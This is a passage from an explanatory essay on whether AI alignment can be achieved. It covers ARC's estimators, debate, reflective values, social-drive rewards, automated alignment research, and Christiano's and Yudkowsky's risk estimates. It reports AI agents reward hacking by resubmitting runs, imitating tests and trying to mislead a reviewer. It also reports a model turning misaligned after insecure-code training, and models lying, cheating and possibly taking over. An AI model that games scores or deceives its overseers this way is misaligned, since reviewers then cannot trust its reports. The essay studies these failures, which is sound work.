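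A small network shows how one can calculate an average without test runs. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One hidden unit outputs max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), the other outputs max(0, x₁), and the network's output is the first minus twice the second. Averaging 100 random runs typically gives an error of about 0.25. But 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5, and cutting off the negative half of such a curve leaves an average of about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The network's average output is therefore

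0.4 × 5 − 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 1.2.

With more layers this stops being exact, because the hidden units' outputs depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves. ARC's algorithm carries an approximate description of these outputs from layer to layer. It starts with averages and *covariances*, which measure how quantities vary together, and can add numbers describing the departures from a bell curve to improve accuracy.

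The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator that takes no longer than sampling and is at least as accurate on average, provided that it is given an explanation of the particular network no longer than roughly the network itself. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no exact definition of this, but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a rough calculation predicts an average output of 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it is given an explanation for the ones. This is the right way to treat a system that may behave well only because it recognises a test, though it seems perverse for ordinary networks.

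Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple layered networks with random weights. They prove that if the depth is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough, their method estimates a network's average output faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 test runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while sampling would usually have produced no examples of the event.

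This is real progress on a problem that looked hopeless, but it applies to random networks, which do nothing useful or dangerous. Wu and colleagues leave the problem open for trained networks and for very deep or very narrow ones. They also used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, and this worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC had earlier reported partial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimators for random networks.

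Even a full proof of the principle wouldn't be enough for the plan. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe once in 10¹² runs, and there is time for a million runs. Those runs will almost certainly include no catastrophe, so sampling will give an estimate of zero. An estimator that always returns zero would match sampling on this network, but it could never warn of a catastrophe. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This hope goes beyond the principle, but it is reasonable, since the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that look inside a network have beaten naive sampling.

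The final step also turns the estimate into a proxy. Training to lower the estimate favors any network whose danger the estimator underrates, a problem much like that of the railway's overrated crash. ARC therefore wants to develop the explanation alongside the network and have it account for whatever selection training has applied. Watching the training also matters because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code except what the program does.

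Other parts of the plan are barely started. ARC's researcher describes many of the ideas about finding structure as half-baked and says the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of a good outcome or a catastrophe, which he calls the most neglected part of the agenda. An AI judge could label outputs as catastrophic, but a cleverer system might fool it. The plan therefore mainly addresses verification, and for specification it relies on somebody else's solution or on a system that defers to people about hard questions.

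### Debate

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than truths. Researchers have proved that if both systems argue optimally, a judge who can check only short arguments can reach the right answer to very hard questions. This works because the honest system can keep pointing to a flaw in the other's argument until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check.

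Perfect play is a strong assumption, because a dishonest debater can break a false claim into 1,000 steps of which one is wrong, and neither side may be able to find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with this. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability, so the estimator can express doubt without locating the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent steps is not stable, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the whole chain's chance from 37% to 90%.

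Christiano also describes how debate could fail. A system might learn how the world works through an enormous search that nobody can divide into pieces for debaters to argue about. It would then have information that no debate could reveal, such as whether somebody is about to tamper with the cameras.

### What each proof still needs

| Approach | Result | Assumption that carries the weight | Condition not yet met |
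|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizers | Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the baseline | The baseline is safe and contains useful actions | A baseline good enough for new and difficult tasks, over many uses |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system meets its specification according to the world model | The model includes every relevant effect, and the specification covers what matters | A reliable model of how people respond to a general system |
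| Scientist AI | The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, and training doesn't favour them | Evidence that C × R is small for a real network |
| ARC's estimators | Estimates beat sampling for wide random networks of fixed depth | Understanding structure makes rare catastrophes predictable | Estimators for trained networks, and a definition of catastrophe |
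| Prover-estimator debate | An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent | The argument is stable and divides into parts that a judge can assess | A way to bring out knowledge that doesn't divide into such parts |

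## Approaches that rest on argument and experiment

Several of the approaches with proofs still need somebody to define a catastrophe or a good outcome. People could leave that job to the system itself. They could also copy whatever makes most humans decent, or keep training models as AI companies do now, on examples, ratings and written principles, until they behave well. No theorem supports any of these approaches, but there are reasons to take each seriously.

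### What people would want on reflection

Suppose the manager asks for an antibody that she thinks binds to the protein she studies. It doesn't, and a cheaper one does. An assistant that follows her words buys the wrong antibody, while one that follows what she would ask for if she knew the facts buys the right one. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed extending this idea to everybody and to every question. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more like the people they wish they were. A system with this goal would:

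1. model what people want and how they change their minds,
2. predict what they would want after these improvements,
3. act where the predictions largely agree, and hold back where they conflict.

This is a form of what Nick Bostrom called *indirect normativity* in *Superintelligence* (2014), which means specifying a way to find the right values. Dearnaley's sketch of an aligned superintelligence, with its corrections for drunkenness and changes of mind, is one version.

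The attraction of these approaches is that people can build the system without first settling moral philosophy or making their present opinions permanent. If people in 1700 had given a powerful machine a fixed list of their values, the list might well have allowed slavery. New evidence might also resolve some disagreements. If the student learned that synthetic antibodies work just as well, she and the technician would no longer disagree.

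The proposal is circular because it has to say what counts as improving a person's judgement, which is itself a question of values. The student might become wiser by reading moral philosophy or by looking after rabbits for a month, and the two might lead her to different conclusions. Somebody also has to decide whether the wishes of children and future people count. Asking what people would want on reflection can't settle these questions, because it already requires a method of reflection.

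A small model shows why this matters. Let v, between 0 and 1, be the weight that somebody gives to the interests of animals, and suppose that each round of reflection by her own standards changes it to

P(v) = 3v² − 2v³.

Someone who starts at 0.6 first moves to about 0.65 and ends up close to 1, while someone who starts at 0.4 first moves to about 0.35 and ends up close to 0. Both can then reflect for as long as they like without changing their minds again, so a view that survives reflection isn't thereby shown to be right. The formula is invented, but nothing guarantees that real reflection has only one endpoint.

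The proposal can still be useful despite this, because people do learn to reason better, even though they have to start from the reasoning they already have. But the designers must choose a starting procedure, just as an observer of human behaviour has to assume something about how people choose. The choice matters less if the value function only has to be safe enough, but it matters a great deal in cases like the four worlds, where a system could act irreversibly on one answer. People could keep a veto over the result, but people in 1700 might have used such a veto to keep slavery.

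There is also the practical problem that the system needs the goal before it is clever enough to work out what the goal implies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make a complicated description like "what an idealized version of us would want" the sole motivation of the kind of system he studies. He has ideas only for goals that are simple or concrete, that are immediately checkable, or that concern people's feelings.

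Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that a general system would improve its own values by thinking about them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and heroes, which is why somebody can want sweets and wish she didn't. An AI system that didn't care about impressing anyone would reflect only on how to get more of what it already wanted. If he is right, reflection would improve a system's values only if the system already had something like human social drives.

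### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes sees the brain as a reinforcement learning system whose reward function contains dozens of innate drives, such as one that makes eating pleasant when a person is hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that sets the goals of that learning. Programmers who built a general AI system on the same plan would have to write the second part themselves, and Byrnes wants to know what they should put in it.

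He thinks one brain circuit produces four kinds of reward. Which kind a person gets depends on whether she regards someone as a friend and whether that someone is thinking about her.

| | He isn't thinking about her | He is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| She sees him as a friend | *Sympathy Reward*: his pleasure feels good to her, and his pain feels bad | *Approval Reward*: it feels good if he is pleased with her, and bad if he isn't |
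| She sees him as an enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: his suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: picking a fight with him feels good |

Byrnes would like to leave out the bottom row, but he worries that a system may need a little spite, perhaps only during training, to simulate other people's feelings properly.

These rewards work differently from the points in a typical training program. *Social drives 1* explains the difference using the example of a spider. If the brain punished a person only for *seeing* a spider, she would learn to shut her eyes. Byrnes argues that the punishment itself generalises from seeing a spider to believing that one is near, so shutting her eyes brings no relief. In the same way, Approval Reward spreads from friends who are present to friends who are only imagined, so a technician who thinks of faking a temperature log can feel ashamed before she touches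 it.

Byrnes expects a different result if somebody secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following a rule. The robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, and would have no objection to breaking them when nobody is watching. Unlike Approval Reward, which responds to what a person is thinking, the button responds to what the robot appears to do.

Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful system because it creates a goal about outcomes: more pleasure and less pain. The system could achieve this most thoroughly by strapping everybody to tables and giving them heroin, or by replacing people with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who objected. People have a weak version of the same impulse, which could lead someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but Approval Reward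 usually outweighs it because people also take pride in respecting one another's wishes.

Adding approval to sympathy is not enough. Suppose a person's ordinary life scores 6 for pleasure and a drugged one scores 10, and the system loses 100 points of pride if it carries out any plan that overrides people's wishes. It would not drug ten people, because that gains it only 40 points, but it would drug a thousand, because that gains it 4,000. If it lost 5 points *for each person* it overrode, it would refrain at any scale. So it matters how the force of pride grows with the system's abilities. Hardly anyone has had the chance to drug a thousand people, so human experience is a poor guide to how pride should grow.

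### What could go wrong with borrowed instincts

One danger is that the system cares about the wrong things. People often fail to sympathise with those who suffer, partly because of Sympathy Reward. Other people's pain is unpleasant, so they are tempted to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or really doing fine. An AI system with the same reward could find it easier to ignore misery than to relieve it. It could also make the opposite mistake and devote resources to the welfare of things that cannot suffer, such as teddy bears.

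Byrnes suggests using ordinary face and voice recognition software to direct the system's sympathy. He leans towards having the system care only about people, with animals benefiting to the extent that people want them to. The rabbits' welfare would then depend on whether the technician persuades the student.

Another danger is that decency depends on a balance of power, as Byrnes's imagined pessimist argued when he attributed honesty to the fear of getting caught. The optimist replies by examining the same feelings more closely. Byrnes is anxious about lying even when the listener wouldn't much mind, but hardly anxious about annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. Fear of disapproval would produce the reverse pattern. He infers that he is honest mainly because he takes pride in it, and concludes that such pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only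 if it forms in the right way. That is a reasonable reading of his feelings, but the evidence comes from one man, and he has never had much power over anyone.

Byrnes thinks the right way starts from something the system already likes. A man may become proud of his wine expertise because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loved wine first and then came to admire others who loved it. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI because people don't always approve of a system because it was honest, which makes seeming honest easier to learn than being honest. He would rather build a system that hates being confused, and hopes this would develop into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

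He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits that it resembles him. It would advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI. This is his favourite plan, and he says the others he can think of look worse. He still expects it to fail, for example because people might ignore the advice.

The third danger he discusses is that a system that wants everybody to feel pleasure, but is too proud to break social norms, might shift the norms a little each year until drugging people was normal. The optimist replies that pride in one's conduct can include foresight, so the system would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a very strong one would override everything else, so some strength in between ought to work.

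Byrnes accepts that the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but the argument from a middle setting has a gap. In the example with the flat loss of 100 points, drugging N people gains 4sN points, where s is the strength of Sympathy Reward, so the system refrains only if s is below 25/N. That limit is 2.5 for ten people but about 0.000000003 for eight billion, which is probably too weak to make the system care about anyone. A setting that worked in the laboratory could therefore fail when the system became more powerful.

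The programmers also have to decide how long to keep correcting the system's gut reactions. If they never stop, the system will eventually find situations where the ratings reward the wrong thing, another instance of Goodhart's law. If they stop, earlier corrections may lose their meaning as the system's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes used to reject both options and conclude that no solution existed. He now thinks this was a mistake, since human societies face the same choice, and mostly favours continuing the corrections.

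All of this depends on unconfirmed neuroscience. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says the two groups of brain cells that he thinks register friends and enemies are probably among the hundreds that nobody has studied. Even if he is right about the brain, nobody has yet worked out how to write the reward function.

### Feedback and written principles

Language models may already have something like Approval Reward, because they learn from text by people who have it. A company first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of this text, then trains it on examples of good answers and on human ratings. In constitutional AI, the model also criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles and learns from the improved versions. A model also does much of the rating in place of people.

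The resulting motives may not be much like human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they don't need to be, as long as they produce safe behaviour on every dangerous input the system actually meets. The essay concedes that this leaves some worries unanswered, including that a system might find a harmful plan its scruples allow.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why imitation tends to make models nice and why this may not last. He guesses that a model's chance of producing a correct proof of some difficult theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% once it has learned to predict text, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That is about 164 doublings, 156 of which come from imitation, the text-prediction stage. By this estimate, most of the model's skill comes from behaving as people do,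 and it picks up human habits in the process.

But the last eight doublings are enough to change a model's character. They multiply the chance of a correct proof by 300, and if training accidentally rewarded a dishonest trick, they could make that trick 300 times as common too.

Byrnes thinks this is already happening to some extent. Ratings favour nice answers whether the model would stay nice or would turn on people when it got the chance, so they don't favour one kind of model over the other. Training on checkable problems rewards success however the model achieves it, which favours cheating. As evidence, he cites heavy users' reports that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than the previous generation. Such reports are fairly weak evidence, and some of the early training problems had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. Developers can fix these bugs, but Byrnes doesn't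 know whether that would remove the effect entirely.

### A narrow lesson that spread

Experiments show that a model's good behaviour can be easy to undo. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. When they then asked the model selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

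In another version the code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code to use in a class on computer security, and the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned from the original examples to behave like the sort of character who would secretly sabotage a stranger's program, as well as learning a coding habit.

The laboratory retrains its assistant every month on recent orders, so if some of those orders quietly cut corners, the assistant might learn to do the same in matters unrelated to ordering. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that safe values are impossible to install. It shows that one set of examples makes a model behave badly, and the version with the security class shows that a small change to the examples prevents this. Since a narrow set of bad examples can affect a model's behavior so widely, a narrow set of good ones may too.

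### Automating the repairs

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether training can remove known failures. AI agents did the research, using Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three authors work. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results.

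For each test of a failure, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 80% on one test would close half the gap to 100%. If it also raised the score on a second test from 50% to 55%, it would close a tenth of that gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. For the two tests in this example, the mean is √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.22. A method scored zero if it left any test score unimproved, so the agents couldn't succeed by exploiting a single test. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

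The agents made progress on all ten failures, and in each case their best method also improved on the untreated model's result in a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the bad behaviour in conversations with an automated auditor that tries to provoke it. Training against only one test didn't generalise in this way, which adds to the evidence from CoinRun in favour of varied training.

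The mitigation was only partial, however. Two of the runs on sycophancy closed just 23% and 29% of the gap. The larger models were also still small by the standards of 2026, and none of the models had a real opportunity to take power from anyone. Success at 4.7 times the size is some reason to expect the method to work on the next model up, but much less reason to expect it to work on a system that could get away with disobeying, because no such system was tested.

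Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour and beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because they could try something, see the result and try again, while the humans had one attempt. The best of about 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. For three of the seven failures, the agents had very little to beat, because no human idea both passed the check on abilities and scored above zero. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them, which is perhaps more telling than the comparison.

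In another experiment, the somewhat less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures together because fixing one can make another worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on the automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

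A weaker model thus nearly matched a company's whole training effort on a stronger one, with far fewer examples than published training programmes use. This impressive result fits the hope that narrow training can generalise in good ways as well as bad ones. But the agent was trying to raise its score on this audit, which covers only ten known failures, while Anthropic's training has to deal with everything else as well. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training that worries Byrnes most.

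The approach needs a test for each failure, and nobody can write a test for an unforeseen one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier generations to forecast which new failures the next generation will show. They also expect some failures to appear only in work that lasts for days, where an agent can't try hundreds of ideas. Alignment might then keep improving but fall behind capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

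### When the researcher cheats

The agents' own conduct is also evidence. Chen and colleagues found that agents built on Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) even though they knew the rules. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, reasoning that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten it made training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, and only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed.

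These agents sometimes broke a rule to get a higher score, with no apparent intent to harm anybody. This is reward hacking, one of the ten faults they were supposed to be repairing in other models. The damage was small in this setting because separate software kept the hidden tests out of their reach and a monitor read their reasoning afterwards. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor that confirmed the 39 cases was another copy of Opus 4.8, so the count would miss any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

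## How much optimism the missing proof justifies

Nobody knows a method that would reliably make a general AI system safe, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. Paul Christiano finds the lack of a proof somewhat encouraging, though less so than people sometimes think he does.

### Christiano's argument

When Christiano wrote *My research methodology* in 2021, he was looking for a training method that would work in the worst case, whatever neural networks turned out to be like, and that developers could afford to use. It had to prevent *egregious misalignment*, his term for a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. His argument from the missing proof goes roughly like this:

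1. Problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in a solution or a clear account of why there is none.
2. Worst-case alignment is more like those problems than like a messy practical one.
3. So if no method works in the worst case, there is a good chance that people can say something about why.
4. He doesn't yet see any good reason why alignment is impossible.
5. So there is some ground for thinking that a method exists.

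He claims very little for step 5, calling it a reason to be "a bit more optimistic for now".

Premise 1 has exceptions, and Christiano names one, the P versus NP problem. This is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and it has been open since 1971. He adds that even there, researchers have proved results about why the question is so hard to settle.

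A bigger weakness is that premise 3 is about what people can find out eventually, while premise 4 is about what they had found out by 2021. Leonardo da Vinci mocked the seekers of perpetual motion in 1494, but physicists couldn't explain why the seekers failed until they established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. In 1600, the lack of an explanation was very poor evidence that a perpetual motion machine could work.

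Christiano gave a 25–50% chance that researchers can find a method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. Defending the upper figure, he said his 50% chance that the task is possible came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. He also tentatively guessed that there was a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that AI will turn out well, because a method could fail in the worst case and still work on the systems people build.

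The missing proof was only one of the intuitions behind his optimism. He had felt almost hopeless ten years earlier, but had since seen one obstacle after another become more manageable. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and then work at scale, and he thought alignment might be solved the same way. He also felt strongly that if code he wrote began searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake.

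Readers argued about that last intuition. One objected that egregious misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Another answered that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet it's a safe bet that a newly finished bridge will stand. The reply was that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and nobody can do that for AI yet. That fairly describes what people know, but it isn't evidence that no such sketch exists. Christiano compared the problem to a malicious file that makes a computer record every keystroke when someone unzips it. This may happen without extensive countermeasures, but well-written software should be able to prevent it.

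One big reason he gave for being more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems was that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". The word "plausible" is vague, and it isn't clear which facts about the world a method may rely on. He hoped that there was an exact problem underneath, as there was in cryptography, where researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret before they had good definitions of secrecy. That hope is reasonable, but the imprecision weakens his argument from the missing proof. A theorem needs defined terms, so the vaguer the problem is, the less surprising it is that no one has proved it unsolvable.

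### The missing proof in numbers

Suppose somebody starts out 70% sure that safe values are achievable. Let d be the chance that, if they weren't, somebody would have proved it by now. If they are achievable, there is no valid proof to find, so its absence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that safe values are achievable, given that nobody has a proof, is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − d)).

Suppose also that, if safe values are achievable, people have a 30% chance of achieving them before somebody builds a dangerous system.

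| Chance that a proof would have turned up by now (d) | Safe values are achievable | People achieve them in time |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the missing proof | 70% | 21% |
| 10% | 72% | 22% |
| 50% | 82% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 29% |

The last column changes little. Even complete certainty that safe values are achievable would raise it only to 30%, because in this example people usually fail by being too late.

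The true value of d is probably nearer 10% than 90%. Fermat stated his Last Theorem, which fits on one line, around 1637, but the proof didn't appear until 1995. Only a small number of people have worked on alignment, for a few decades, and they don't agree on what "safe" means. On the other hand, Arvan, who calls alignment "a fool's errand" in Scientific American, and Yao have both announced impossibility proofs. Each failed attempt by a capable person makes it a little more likely that no such proof exists.

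It is also easy to count the missing proof twice. Someone who arrived at 70% knowing there was no proof has already taken that into account, and shouldn't raise the figure again. Christiano's 50% also already accounts for the missing proof.

### The missing solution

Nobody has found a solution either, and that counts in the other direction. Let s be the chance that, if safe values were achievable, somebody would already have found a convincing way to achieve them. The odds in favour of achievability are then multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − d). Starting again from 70%:

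| | s = 10% | s = 50% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10% | 70% | 56% | 21% |
| d = 50% | 81% | 70% | 32% |
| d = 90% | 95% | 92% | 70% |

If an impossibility proof and a solution were equally likely to have been found by now, the lack of both would not be evidence either way. Someone who cites only the missing proof as a reason for optimism is therefore assuming that a proof would have been easier to find than a solution. That may be true, since a proof needs only pen and paper, while a solution may need experiments on systems that don't exist yet. But a proof could also be harder to find, because it has to rule out every possible approach, while a solution needs only one that works.

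The lack of a solution reduces the chance of achieving safe values in time much more than the chance that they are achievable at all. Suppose that, if they are achievable, the 30% chance of finding a solution in time is spread evenly over the ten years before somebody builds a dangerous system, and that five of those years pass without one. The chance that safe values are achievable falls only from 70% to 66%. But half the time has gone, so the chance of achieving them in time falls from 21% to 12%. If an impossibility proof that exists would have had a 50% chance of being found in those five years, its absence raises the 12% to only 14%.

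People who work on the problem agree that the solution is missing. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the company was not clearly on track to have one, and put the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of prover-estimator debate, is slightly more hopeful. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarises, he says that the companies' plans might work but that he sees no compelling evidence that they will survive the transition to superintelligence. None of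 the three claims that a plan is impossible, and Hubinger's "not yet" is compatible with one existing.

### What Christiano thinks now

Christiano was much more alarmed by November 2026. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because people won't take the very fastest path, but thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He stressed that any such figure is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to derive it from.

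In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of a takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

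This is consistent with what he wrote in 2021, because the earlier estimates concern whether a method exists that would work in the worst case, and the later ones concern what will happen if companies continue as they are. He still finds it "very peculiar" that people should end up in conflict with programs they wrote to do what they wanted. His view of the timing changed most. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. His views show how little follows from the missing proof, since he can believe that a solution may well exist and still want companies to pause.

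### Possible in principle, too late in practice

Yudkowsky is a still clearer example of someone who thinks the problem is solvable in principle but expects disaster. He wrote in 2022 that none of the difficulties on his list was impossible for human scientists to overcome if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future with the simple ideas that turn out to work, but he expects disaster because they don't have one.

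He is pessimistic even under a lenient definition of safety. He said he would accept a system that could do one task powerful enough to prevent others from building a dangerous AI, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard doesn't require the system to solve ethical dilemmas correctly.

Yudkowsky thinks people lack time and the chance to try again. He expected that within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Suppose also that each attempt to align a powerful system has a 5% chance of working. The probability that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 99.4%, but if the first failure kills everybody, the probability of success is only 5%. Yudkowsky already believes that safe values are achievable, so Christiano's argument that nobody has proved otherwise can't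 make him more hopeful.

The weak point in his case is how little he expects people to learn from systems that are too weak to kill everybody. He argues that some problems will appear only once a system is dangerous, for example when it has a real opportunity to overpower its developers. Yet systems have already cheated on tests and broken into other companies' computers, so at least some serious problems appear early enough to study. In 2021 Christiano and one of his critics disagreed about how likely it was that improvising would work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. Christiano thought it much more likely, and he considered this a larger source of their disagreement than his hopes for new alignment techniques. Christiano may have been right, but being able to study a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it in time.

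*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, but says that sufficiently aggressive policy can avert it. The example that starts at 21% supports concentrating on gaining time. A proof that safe values are achievable would raise the chance of success to 30%, while giving researchers enough extra time to double their chance of finding a method, from 30% to 60%, would raise it to 42%.

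### Hilbert's confidence

Remmelt Ellen thinks even Yudkowsky is too sure that the problem can be solved, and points out that the founders of a field can be wrong about whether its central problem has a solution. Ellen's example is the mathematician David Hilbert, who had spent decades trying to secure the foundations of mathematics. On 8 September 1930 Hilbert declared, "We must know. We will know!" The day before, in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem, which showed that no consistent set of axioms of the kind Hilbert wanted could settle every question, even in arithmetic.

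The comparison with Hilbert's programme is a fair warning, because someone using Christiano's reasoning in 1929 would have become more confident in the programme just before it failed. But it is only one case, and people also wrongly thought that powered flight and steering a rocket to the Moon were impossible. Ellen mentions both and grants that, by such cases, alignment could be solvable but very hard. He expects otherwise because of Landry's argument that artificial parts will evolve to make the Earth uninhabitable, and the comparison with Hilbert doesn't fill the gaps in that argument.

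Ellen's best suggestion is for a funder that has bet tens of millions of dollars on finding a solution to spend a few million on finding out whether one exists. This would help even if no proof emerged, because the absence of a proof is weak evidence when hardly anyone has looked for one, but would be much stronger evidence after a thorough search.

### Yampolskiy and the demand for certainty

Roman Yampolskiy, whose survey of impossibility results supplied several of the arguments, believes the problem is unsolvable. In a paper that the writer Claire Berlinski quotes alongside her interview with him, he says people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less than 100% isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

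The claim about 100% safety is probably right, but the standard is too strict. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. An AI system with a one-in-a-billion yearly risk of causing a catastrophe would be about ten times less dangerous than that, yet it would still fail Yampolskiy's standard. He doesn't apply the standard consistently. In the same paper, he compares his result to Gödel's, which didn't make mathematicians give up, and he wants more money for safety research because he thinks AI becomes safer in proportion to the effort people make.

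He also says that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. They sometimes do, but they usually show that a problem is solvable by solving it, and many researchers have spent years on P versus NP without knowing whether anyone can settle it. His complaint is stronger as a reply to anyone who assumes that control is possible.

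In Berlinski's excerpt, Yudkowsky distinguishes two meanings of "impossible". It can mean a mathematical proof, from stated axioms, that something can't be done, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is aiming for a proof. Most claims that alignment is impossible have been of the second kind.

### *AI Alignment Is Impossible*

A 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, by a philosopher who specialises in the foundations of moral reasoning, begins with two possible reasons AI might not kill everybody, which are that it can't or that it doesn't want to. Companies are working hard to make AI more capable, so people have to rely on it not wanting to. The essay compares humanity's position to that of some bats in Washington, whose protected status reportedly helped delay repairs to a sewer until it burst. Many readers couldn't believe that anyone had put the bats first.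 A very capable AI that wanted land in Phoenix for a solar farm might find it just as hard to believe that anyone would put the people living there first.

The argument that it can't be made to care is a dilemma:

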